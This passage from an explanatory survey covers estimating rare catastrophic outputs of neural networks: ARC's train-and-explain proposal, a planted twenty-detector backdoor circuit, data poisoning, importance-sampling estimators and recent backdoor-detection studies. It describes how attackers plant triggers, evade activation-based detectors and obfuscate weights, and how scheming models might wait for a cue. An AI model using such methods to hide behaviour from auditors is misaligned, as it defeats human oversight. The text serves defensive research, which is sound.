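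Dense connections add to the difficulty caused by the number of parameters. The threshold unit in the constructed circuit is easy to read because its twenty weights are all 1 and nothing else interferes with them. But most of the eleven unexplained units in the 432-parameter network have dense connections to the others, and an auditor would have to find a planted circuit among connections like those.

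## Using the training history as evidence

A developer who trains a network can record its starting weights, every training example and every update, and so could in principle watch a planted circuit form. Somebody who receives only the finished weights has to search for the circuit among dense connections. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update: Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes building the estimator's advice during training.

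### Training and explaining side by side

The basic matching sampling principle claims only that good advice exists for every setting of the weights. A second version, which the Center calls "train and explain", adds a way to produce it. Let s be the random bits that a training run uses, which determine the initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. A training algorithm turns s into weights θ, and an explaining algorithm turns the same s into advice π:

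θ = Train(s) and π = Explain(s).

The conjecture is that each architecture has a single estimator, and each training algorithm has an explaining algorithm, such that the estimator matches sampling when given θ and π. The limits on running time and advice length are unchanged, but the limit on squared error now applies to an average over random seeds as well as random contexts.

If both algorithms have unlimited computing power, this reduces to the basic principle, because the training algorithm can pick the worst possible weights and the explaining algorithm can pick the most helpful advice. The hope is that whatever limit we put on the training algorithm's time or memory, some explaining algorithm can work within the same limit. Training and explaining a network would then take at most twice the resources of training alone, which the Center calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

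The explaining algorithm would add to the advice as training adds structure to the weights. For two-layer networks, for example, the Center wants an algorithm that reads the full transcript of stochastic gradient descent and writes the advice in time proportional to the transcript's length. The Center believes it can learn the necessary summaries of the network's output this way.

The guarantee would apply to a specific training algorithm and the explaining algorithm paired with it, because each training algorithm can have a different explaining algorithm. It would not cover weights produced by another process. It would also hold only on average over seeds, so the estimator could fail completely on one seed in a million. That is acceptable if nobody chooses the seed, but an attacker with enough computing power could search for a bad one.

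### Why the transcript should contain the explanation

The threshold unit's weights are too unusual to be a random draw, so some process must have selected them. That process must have run computations that depended on the structure it was selecting. An observer with the same inputs and similar resources could repeat those computations and record the results.

The training seed can reveal information that is hard to extract from the finished weights. Suppose a training algorithm uses its seed to pick two large primes, stores only their product in the network, and makes the network misbehave on any input containing both primes. Someone with only the weights would have to factor the product to find such an input, but an explaining algorithm with the seed could copy the primes into the advice.

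In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Mike Winer applies the same reasoning to knowledge about the world. Whenever the model learns a fact, the advice should come to include it too. If a model's harmful plan relied on chemistry that no human knows, the estimated probability of catastrophe would still reflect that chemistry. Some people ask Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is certain to be honest, and he thinks that is loosely correct.

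However, the information may not be in a usable form. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a complete description of the network is very short. But learning anything from that description would require repeating the training. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the previous one and faster to run.

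Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, regards this as the riskier of its two main bets. In *Returning to ARC*, he considers it very likely that good explanations exist for what networks do, but gives less than even odds to the second bet, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. His main evidence for the second bet is that mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviours, so perhaps it could find the explanations too.

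The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but not strong, because mathematicians tend to study phenomena on which they can make progress, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not anybody could explain it. The Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* already identified finding explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

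### A circuit learned from doctored data

How much a training record helps with a planted circuit depends on how the circuit got into the network. The following analysis of three possible origins, including its figures, is a constructed example and does not come from the Center.

Suppose first that an attacker adds 1,000 doctored examples to a training set of a billion. Each contains the whole trigger and gives the planted output as the right answer. The developer doesn't notice them but records the entire training run.

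The training history contains the common cause. When gradient descent processes an example, it changes each weight in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies. An ordinary example rarely activates more than one or two of the twenty detectors, so it leaves most of their weights into the threshold unit unchanged. A doctored example activates all twenty and changes all twenty weights by the same amount. We would not expect more than seven detectors to fire together on any of a billion ordinary examples. An explaining algorithm that tracked which weights change together could therefore find the right group without searching through 3 × 10²⁹ possible groups. This would be harder early in training, while the detectors were still forming.

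Surprise accounting also gives a different answer on the training data. On the stated input distribution, describing the common cause saves too few bits to be worthwhile. On the training data, it saves about 113 bits per doctored example, or roughly 110,000 bits in total, while describing the trigger takes a few hundred bits. The attacker needs enough doctored examples for the network to learn the trigger, and those examples make the trigger worth describing.

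The record does not contain q, the trigger's rate on the stated distribution. The trigger appears in one training example in a million only because the attacker put it there. An estimator that used this frequency would return 10⁻⁶, which is 1,000 times too high but far more useful than 10⁻⁴⁰.

### A circuit written into the weights afterwards

Now suppose the training data was clean, but after training somebody picks twenty existing units that respond to different parts of a trigger and overwrites a later unit's 256 incoming weights with twenty 1s and 236 zeros. The training record may explain how each of the twenty units formed, but it predates the planted circuit. An estimator that combined advice from training with the new weights might work out that the later unit now computes an AND, but it would have no information about a common cause and would still return 10⁻⁴⁰.

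The record includes the weights at the end of training, so a developer who compares them with the current weights will discover the edit immediately. The comparison also shows which weights changed. That is enough to establish the first two steps of the correction, that the weights are not a random draw and that they compute an AND. It does not show what the editor expected to activate all twenty units at once. An editor could hide the location of the change by slightly retraining the whole network, but the two sets of weights would still differ.

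The developer would not need a corrected estimate in this case, because restoring the recorded weights would remove the circuit. The record is useful here mainly for detecting tampering.

Train and explain formally covers such an edit if we count the edit as the last step of the training algorithm. Some explaining algorithm would then receive a record of the edit and could describe it. But the developer uses the explaining algorithm for the training process they think produced the weights.

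### A finished model with no record

In the third case, the developer downloads or buys a finished model, with no transcript and no earlier copy of the weights for comparison. The unusual weights and the AND are still there to find, but train and explain does not apply because the explaining algorithm has no input. The basic principle still implies that good advice exists for this model, but it doesn't provide a way to find it.

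Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, similarly sorts AI companies' security into three cases. In the best case, a company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way and prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. In the second, it prevents swapping but does not track the data, and in the third it does neither reliably. The author suspected that frontier companies were in the third case in January 2026. If so, a company couldn't assume that its training records described the model it had deployed, even if it had trained that model itself.

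According to the note, companies will more likely than not have tamper-proof tracking by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI could speed up the engineering, but they may need to start building the infrastructure well in advance. A developer cannot reconstruct a complete transcript later if nobody kept the data.

### Advice that the estimator cannot check

The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for not requiring the estimator to verify its advice. The first is that a solution to the "train and explain" problem would already guarantee accuracy, on average over the randomness of training. This guarantee depends on the developer running the right explaining algorithm, not on whether the estimator can check the result.

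The second reason is that some useful advice has no short proof. One example is a report that training tried many random settings and kept the most extreme. Suppose it tried a million settings whose average outputs follow a bell curve, and kept the highest. The winner should be about 4.9 standard deviations above the typical setting, and the estimator can adjust for that. But the winning weights alone do not show that there were a million attempts.

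The Center considered a version with verifiable advice, which would give the estimator more time to compensate for this kind of selection. It dislikes that version partly because it doesn't expect the extra time to be feasible. A constructed calculation suggests why. Choosing the most extreme of 2ᵏ random functions increases the squared deviation by a factor of about 1.4k, so the estimator would need roughly that many times as long to compensate. If k is the number of bits in the weights of a trillion-parameter network, the factor is above ten trillion.

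Trusting the advice is reasonable when the developer runs both algorithms on a secure system, but not when the adviser may be the attacker. Verification can catch false statements but not omissions, so it would not help against a supplier who describes the detectors accurately and leaves out the trigger. An employee who can doctor the training data may also be able to delete part of the advice.

A buyer could ask the supplier for the seed, data and code instead of the advice, and rerun the training. If this reproduces the weights exactly, the buyer has a genuine transcript and can apply a trusted explaining algorithm to it. The check takes as much compute as the original training, and small differences in how parallel hardware orders its arithmetic can prevent an exact match.

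Even an exact match would not rule out that the supplier tried thousands of seeds and handed over only the one on which the explaining algorithm fails. The transcript of that run would be genuine, but it would not show how the supplier chose the seed.

### Learning how often the trigger appears

Even complete and honest advice about the network may not include q. In his critical essay *Low Probability Estimation*, former researcher David Matolcsi bases one of his main objections on this kind of gap. He gives the example of prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where a record of training would not help if the model never learned how the three properties are correlated.

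In his 2026 account for the Alignment Research Center, Winer replies by treating the inputs and the model differently. He agrees that nobody can work out mechanistically how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so developers have to measure it. They would learn the input distribution from samples, then analyse mechanistically what the model does on that distribution. His reason is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the parameters of nature that way.

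In the simplest example, a network has one input, drawn from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. The developer estimates the mean from samples, then calculates the network's average output over the fitted Gaussian. The squared error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The same is true when the developer runs the network on each sample and averages the outputs, but the error is then larger for the same number of samples.

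For rare events, the difference can be very large. In a constructed example, the inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output occurs when the input exceeds 6, which happens about once in a billion inputs. Ten thousand samples determine the mean to within about 0.01, which typically gives the rate to within about 6%. Running the network on the same samples would almost certainly never produce the output.

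This accuracy depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If one input in a million is instead exactly 10, the true rate is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the estimate, and ten thousand samples have only a 1% chance of including such an input. The Gaussian assumption fails here for the same reason the presumption of independence fails on the trigger. Winer acknowledges that the approach probably needs some prior assumptions about the input distribution.

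Samples are more useful once the advice has identified the trigger, because we can then search them for it. Searching text for twenty known words takes much less compute than running a large network on it. If a company has logs of a hundred billion prompts (again a made-up figure), a trigger with q = 10⁻⁹ will appear in about 100 of them, enough to estimate q to within about 10%.

Winer mentions the more serious limitation only in a footnote, which makes an exception for "fears of data poisoning". A planted trigger falls under this exception. The attacker chose its words and can decide when to type them, so q depends on the attacker's behavior. The logs may give an accurate rate for last year and still be of little use for predicting next month's.

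### What the model knows

Matolcsi doubts that the Center can estimate such probabilities even when the input distribution is fully specified. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. This example has no unknown q, but he thinks the threat could come about in too many unlikely ways for anyone to estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

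The Center usually responds that its estimates only have to be as good as what the model knows. Matolcsi is not satisfied with this because he thinks the phrase "what the model knows" has no clear meaning. It might refer to probabilities that are implicit in the weights because training shaped them, which people at the Center also described as what gradient descent "knows". Matolcsi still could not explain this idea after a year there.

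The phrase might instead refer to a belief that the model uses when it plans. A scheming model may have some estimate of how soon its signal to act will appear, which a developer would like to extract. Matolcsi finds this meaning clearer, but he thinks it turns the task into the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal knowledge it might otherwise withhold. He thinks calculating how distributions pass through a network would not help, because the belief exists in the one run where the model is planning.

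The standard may be too weak under either meaning. The planted circuit's weights contain no information about q, so an estimator could have as much information as the model and still have none about how often the trigger appears.

Winer acknowledges that the Center has spent very little time on real-world inputs, though he now sees the problem as a series of well-defined technical questions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano includes solving it among the Center's most ambitious goals. The aim is to separate "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery". Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

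A developer who only wants to remove the planted circuit may not need q. In a talk also titled *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Center describes an algorithm that finds three neurons, each checking a different detail of the input, such as the president's name. The algorithm determines that the bad outcome would follow if all three fired at once, without identifying what would make any of them fire. The developer could then select against networks with that structure.

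The same approach would work on the twenty-detector circuit. It would also flag the second network, in which the detectors are independent and the true rate is 10⁻⁴⁰. That false alarm would do little harm, because removing the circuit would eliminate a behaviour that the network almost never shows. In a densely connected network, however, the same weights might also contribute to useful behaviour, and removing the circuit could damage the rest of the model.

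## Using runs of the model as evidence

A tester who has no training record and can't interpret the weights can still run the network. Random runs would rarely include the trigger, so the tester often needs fewer runs if they choose inputs that are more likely to produce the output and then correct the estimate for that choice. This technique is called importance sampling.

### Sampling from a different distribution

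Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the stated distribution, and S(x) its probability under a second distribution that the tester chooses. Then

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = average of C(M(x)) × D(x)/S(x), for x drawn from S.

The ratio D(x)/S(x) is the input's weight. If an input is a thousand times more likely under S than under D, each occurrence has a weight of one thousandth. The formula is exact as long as S gives nonzero probability to every input in D that produces the output.

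As a constructed example, take the network whose inputs are twenty independent fair bits and which produces the planted output only when all of them are 1. The true rate is 2⁻²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Let S set each bit to 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The string of twenty ones then comes up in 12% of runs, and its weight is (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.84 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand runs should include about 122 hits, which gives an estimate of

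122 × 7.84 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The typical error is about 8.5%. Plain sampling would need roughly 145 million runs to do as well.

The best S contains only inputs that produce the output, in the same proportions as D. Every weight then equals the true rate, so a single run gives the answer. Building this S requires having already solved the problem, but a search can try to approximate it. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton warns against an S that concentrates on a tiny subset of the relevant inputs. Suppose a thousand equally common passwords all produce the output, and S almost always picks the same one. Most estimates will then be about a thousand times too low. Occasionally S will pick one of the other passwords, whose weight is enormous, and the estimate will be far too high.

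Importance sampling works very well on the twenty-detector circuit if the tester knows the trigger. If S inserts the trigger into half of its inputs, each hit has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a hundred runs give the rate to within about ten percent. But the runs only confirm that the trigger produces the output. The trigger's probability of 10⁻⁹ comes from D, so the tester has to be able to calculate an input's probability, which Parulekar and Liu count as a drawback. This is easy if D is a formula or a language model that generates text, but a collection of logged prompts doesn't come with such probabilities.

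### Searches that need partial credit

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it. Wu and Hilton (2024) built two search distributions from gradients in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The gradients indicate how a small change to the input would change the target token's logit, which is the score the model gives that token before picking the token with the highest score.

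Their simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately:

Sᵢ(token) ∝ Dᵢ(token) × exp(sᵢ(token)/T).

Here sᵢ is the average effect, according to the gradient, of putting the token at position i, and T controls how strongly the search favours helpful tokens. The scores and S depend on each other, so the algorithm updates them in turn and averages the estimates from all rounds.

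ITGIS misses combinations of tokens, for example when an output appears only if the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can favour such combinations because it scores the whole input, with S(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(logit(x)/T). It explores this distribution by a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to S in the long run.

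Both methods need inputs that raise the target's logit without making it the largest. The planted circuit never raises the logit partway, because its threshold unit outputs 0 whether none of the detectors fire or nineteen do. The gradient through the unit is therefore zero on every input without the complete trigger. The models that Wu and Hilton tested use a smoother function, the GELU, instead of the ReLU, but this would hardly help. A GELU's slope is slightly negative when its input is well below zero, so it would lead the search away from the trigger.

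Partial credit, meaning a signal that part of the trigger is correct, greatly reduces the number of runs needed to find the trigger. In a constructed example, the trigger is twenty words from a vocabulary of 131,072. If the tester can see each detector's response separately, trying every word in every position takes at most 2.6 million runs. With only the final output visible, the tester has to search 131,072²⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁰². Access to the weights can restore partial credit, because the tester can score inputs by the sum that enters the threshold unit instead of by the output. That works only if the tester knows which unit to look at or has enough compute to try them all, and some designs leave no partial credit anywhere in the network.

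### The experiments on rare tokens

In the experiments described earlier, Wu and Hilton tested their methods on language models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Their eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, Python fragments, Spanish text and a spelling prompt of the form "A for … R for …" with random words in the gaps. They drew each token independently in all eight.

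For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, too few for most of the targets to turn up even once in plain sampling. The measured rates are imprecise at the low end, because a token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would turn up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

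Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the independence-based method in the comparison, uses recorded activations rather than searching for inputs. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and recombines them across runs as though they were independent. In coordinates rescaled to be uncorrelated, a lies along the shortest vector that makes the model output the target, and b is the remainder. The estimate is the fraction of recombined pairs that would produce the target. With 65,536 runs there are 4.3 billion pairs, enough in principle to estimate rates of 10⁻⁹, and a sorting method avoids checking each pair individually.

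The estimate is unbiased if a and b are independent, and most precise if each contributes about half of what the output requires. If a and b have a common cause, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the target needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs on one input in 10,000, and a single rare fact, present in one input in a million, produces both. The 65,536 runs will probably not include that fact. QLD will then combine unusual values of a and b from separate runs and return about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low.

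QLD would fail on the twenty-detector circuit for a simpler reason. The threshold unit would almost certainly output 0 in all 65,536 runs, so no combination of recorded activations could include its effect. The circuit would then add zero to the estimate rather than 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

Squared error hardly penalises an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true rate to the estimate:

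loss = r − ln r − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. When the error is a factor of a thousand, the losses are 992 for the low estimate and 5.9 for the high one. An estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ for a true rate of 10⁻⁹ would have a loss of about 10³¹.

The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each estimate x through a function axᶜ + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens. The constant b sets a floor. This is reasonable for comparing methods on a benchmark, but it corrects the kind of error that matters for a planted circuit, using true rates that a tester of an unfamiliar network would not have.

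On this measure, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which in turn beat a simple Gaussian fit to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one. The Gaussian fit was barely better than always guessing the same number. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. The results also varied a good deal between distributions. ITGIS did much better on Spanish text, while MHIS did better on hexadecimal strings.

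Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the fitted function, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found no input that produced them. Parulekar and Liu also compared their own method, GA-AMLS, with QLD. When the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, since its errors are mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

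GA-AMLS replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It samples activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, generates variations on the survivors and repeats. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions. Each fraction is conditional on the ones before it, unlike the factors in the plain product of firing rates. Among inputs on which at least five of the twenty detectors fire, about one in 1,400 contains the trigger. A tester who could draw 10,000 such inputs from the stated distribution would find the trigger in about seven of them and could correct the estimate. But GA-AMLS samples from a fitted distribution with independent coordinates, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, so by default it would also leave out the common cause.

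Nobody planted a backdoor in any of the models in these experiments, so the results do not directly test how the methods handle one. The experiments also use independent tokens, so the inputs cannot contain a common cause, which rules out the main form of the failure. Wu and Hilton regard independent tokens as a limitation. The Alignment Research Center points out that QLD could handle dependent tokens without modification because it needs only samples, so somebody could test it on them.

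### Searching for a distribution instead of an input

Red-teamers have to find an input that makes the model misbehave. With a good estimator, they would only have to find a distribution of inputs on which it misbehaves with some small probability. Hilton's example is a model that infers the current year from every input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles, and behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Red-teamers could change the dates, but a capable model would probably detect that other details didn't fit, such as the name of the president.

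Hilton proposes to randomise those details. The testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they draw the name at random, and do the same for everything else they can't predict. If they randomise enough, some of the articles should be convincing. Suppose the model checks five details and the testers draw each from 1,000 options, only one of which the model would accept. The probability of a convincing article is then 10⁻¹⁵, too low for sampling to find one in practice. An independence-based estimator could still estimate this probability correctly from the five separate rates, because the testers drew the details independently.

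The estimate would serve as a warning rather than a forecast of how often the model will misbehave, because in 2032 the details would all fit together and the model would misbehave on nearly every input. A member of Hilton's audience asked why the probability on the testers' distribution should represent the probability in deployment. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since testers always have to come up with plausible situations. Under his approach, they only need to produce a list of options that includes the right ones, rather than a convincing article.

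Hilton also hopes testers could specify a distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs that a one-way function such as SHA-256 maps to a long string of zeros. This would be hard to fit into the framework of the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which defines the estimator for uniformly random bits. Testers can put a generator in front of the model to turn random bits into newspaper articles, but no known generator can efficiently produce inputs that map to a long enough string of zeros.

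### Training against the estimate

Methods like QLD gave worse results, but Wu and Hilton still pursue them, mainly because developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimate based on activations could in principle reduce behaviour that no search has triggered.

As with the repeated checks, however, training could lower the estimate without changing the true rate. In the twenty-detector circuit, a penalty proportional to the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ would be too small to affect the weights. A penalty on the estimate's logarithm would affect them, but that logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the twenty firing rates, so training could reduce it by making every detector fire on 0.5% of inputs instead of 1%. The estimate would fall by a factor of about a million, but the true rate would stay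 at 10⁻⁹ because the trigger would still switch on all twenty detectors together, a correlation that the estimator ignores.

Training might instead remove the circuit, which would lower the estimate even further. The outcome depends on which change gradient descent can reach most easily, and the developers couldn't tell from the falling estimate which one had occurred. They would also need a catastrophe detector C that stays reliable under the same training pressure, since the model could learn to produce harmful outputs that C doesn't flag.

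Latent adversarial training, which Wu and Hilton mention as related work, avoids part of this problem. It looks for changes that cause bad behaviour in the model's activations instead of its inputs, and trains the model to behave well despite them. In the planted circuit, raising the threshold unit's output from 0 to 1 would produce the planted output without the trigger, so training could act on the circuit directly. But some of the effort goes into activations that no input could produce.

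### Detecting hidden behaviour

Developers who have trained against an estimator need another way to check the result. Researchers have recently developed several methods for detecting backdoors from a model's activations and tested them on models with planted backdoors.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on around 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for those on which the activations differ most.

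The experimenters tried this on eight backdoored models, four of which other groups had built. On prompts containing the trigger, the difference was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above its average on benign prompts. The weakest signal came from the model with a two-part trigger, which responded only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

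A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that resemble it. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. In a fixed set of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general was 6 standard deviations above the average, which would give an auditor a good lead. However, the experimenters had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues also say that similar prompts help little when the trigger is an arbitrary string.

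Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade the method by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. Without this evasion, the Harry Potter backdoor fired on every triggered prompt, and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. In the most evasive version, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggered prompts. They conclude that hiding the signal means sacrificing the backdoor. This may be too optimistic for catastrophic behaviour, where an attacker might be content with one success in eight. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the most evasive version. However, its backdoor also fired on 2% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which ordinary testing might catch.

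The twenty-detector circuit would be harder to find than the backdoors in these experiments. Those came from training, which evidently left some response to prompts similar to the trigger. In the circuit, each detector fires on about a hundred of the 10,000 harmless prompts, so the copy could learn the detectors. But the threshold unit would never be active on those prompts, and the two models would differ noticeably only on an input with the complete trigger.

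In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that different backdoors have in common. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features, then compared clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts. In one model, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three different backdoors. They tested these features on another backdoor, which they had not used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying a different one produced its behaviour on 89% of clean prompts.

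The experimenters also trained a classifier on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random clean one, was between 0.60 and 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. The best single feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a tester would need to know which feature to use. Suppressing the shared features worked less well on a backdoor that the experimenters had written directly into the weights, where the best of the five reduced the backdoor's success by 42%.

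A feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily help produce the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch to another language in response to a trigger, and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Turning off such features in the attention and MLP parts of the network rarely stopped the switch, but some features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, did control it. An estimator would need to find the features that control the output as well as those that detect the trigger.

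### From an alarm to a rate

None of these detectors outputs a probability, and counting their alarms would not provide one. Suppose a detector flags 90% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a billion prompts will produce about ten million false alarms and about one true one. The alarm rate would be about 1% even if the trigger never appeared. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) would have the same problem, although it reached an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.992 on language-model backdoors. To measure a rate of 10⁻⁹ from alarms alone, the tester would need a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁹ or lower, or almost exact knowledge of the false-alarm rate.

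A detector can still supply the search distribution S for importance sampling. If it flags the Harry Potter prompts, the tester can sample many variations on them, see which ones produce the hidden behaviour, and weight each hit by D(x)/S(x). This gives a proper estimate of how often the behaviour occurs on prompts of that kind. If the model has other triggers that these variations don't include, the estimate is likely to be too low for the behaviour's overall rate.

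According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues amplify features to estimate how often a model that samples its words at random would give a harmful answer to a single prompt. They alter the activations to make harmful answers common, then reweight each answer by its probability under the original model. This works because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The planted circuit is different because the randomness is in the inputs. A tester who forces the threshold unit on will see the planted output every time, but doing so doesn't produce an input whose probability could serve as the weight.

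## What no efficient estimator can be expected to notice

Better evidence can improve an estimate, but results from complexity theory, cryptography and statistics limit what any efficient method can achieve. In most of these results, "efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

### Worst-case hardness

The Alignment Research Center gives a small formula with three clauses: (x₁ or not x₃ or x₄), (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅). Its five variables have 32 possible settings, few enough to check by hand, and 20 of them make all three clauses true, so a random setting satisfies the formula with probability 5/8. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings, and nobody knows an efficient method that always determines whether any of them satisfies it. This problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give one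 for every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

Suppose a network produces a bad output exactly when its input satisfies a given formula with 100 variables. The rate of bad outputs is zero if no setting of the variables satisfies the formula, and at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ otherwise. An estimator that always came within a factor of a million of the true rate would have to return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem. This is why the Center describes accurate estimation for arbitrary functions as "at least NP-hard".

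The argument applies only to relative accuracy, because sampling easily estimates any rate to within 0.001. It also depends on rates that shrink exponentially as the input gets longer. A few billion runs can detect a rate of 10⁻⁹, however complicated the network is, but nobody knows a much faster method that works for arbitrary circuits. In a constructed example, a circuit reads 30 bits and outputs 1 on at most one of the 1.07 billion possible strings. No known general method for finding out whether such a string exists is substantially faster than trying them all.

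If NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, every efficient estimator fails on some circuits, but those may not be the circuits that matter. The twenty-detector network is an easy case, since its rate follows from a short three-step argument.

### Obfuscated weights

Arguments about the weights work only if somebody can read the relevant structure from the weights. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they behave the same but are hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) makes this idea precise. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer who sees an obfuscated version of one can tell which of the two it came from. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient iO obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

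Suppose one network adds up its twenty detectors in a single visible unit, while another of the same size spreads the same calculation over thousands of units. After both are obfuscated, no efficient observer can tell which is which. Such an observer can therefore learn no more about the mechanism from the obfuscated version of the first network than from the second network.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center describes iO as preventing an efficient observer from learning anything except a program's input-output behaviour. That is stronger than what iO guarantees, and cryptographers have proved it impossible for some programs. But iO, together with other standard cryptographic tools, is enough to support his conclusion that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody could obfuscate a model's weights with it.

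A tester with an obfuscated version of the twenty-detector network could not find the threshold unit, identify the detectors or score inputs by the sum that enters the unit. The tester would therefore lose the method that makes estimation take less compute than sampling. Sampling would still work, because obfuscation preserves behaviour, and a billion runs would produce about one hit.

### The backdoor-defence game

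Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study what a defender can do when an attacker may modify a model in any way. They define a game for a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an input distribution D and an ordinary function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
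3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the full description of the function and has to say which pair it is.

Guessing wins half the time. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender's strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

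Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen f. Suppose instead that the attacker sees the trigger x* before choosing f, and that the class consists of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker can pick an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. Whether the defender receives f or f*, it almost always gets a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input on which the function outputs 0. The two cases look identical because the attacker has removed the special output at x* instead of adding one.

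Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, and they say the flaw in the analogy is that a backdoor's trigger is random. A deceptive model's cue for misbehaving would come from its architecture and training data, and its strategy need not work for a randomly chosen cue.

#### Defenders with unlimited computing power

The VC dimension of a class measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest achievable confidence is

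max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

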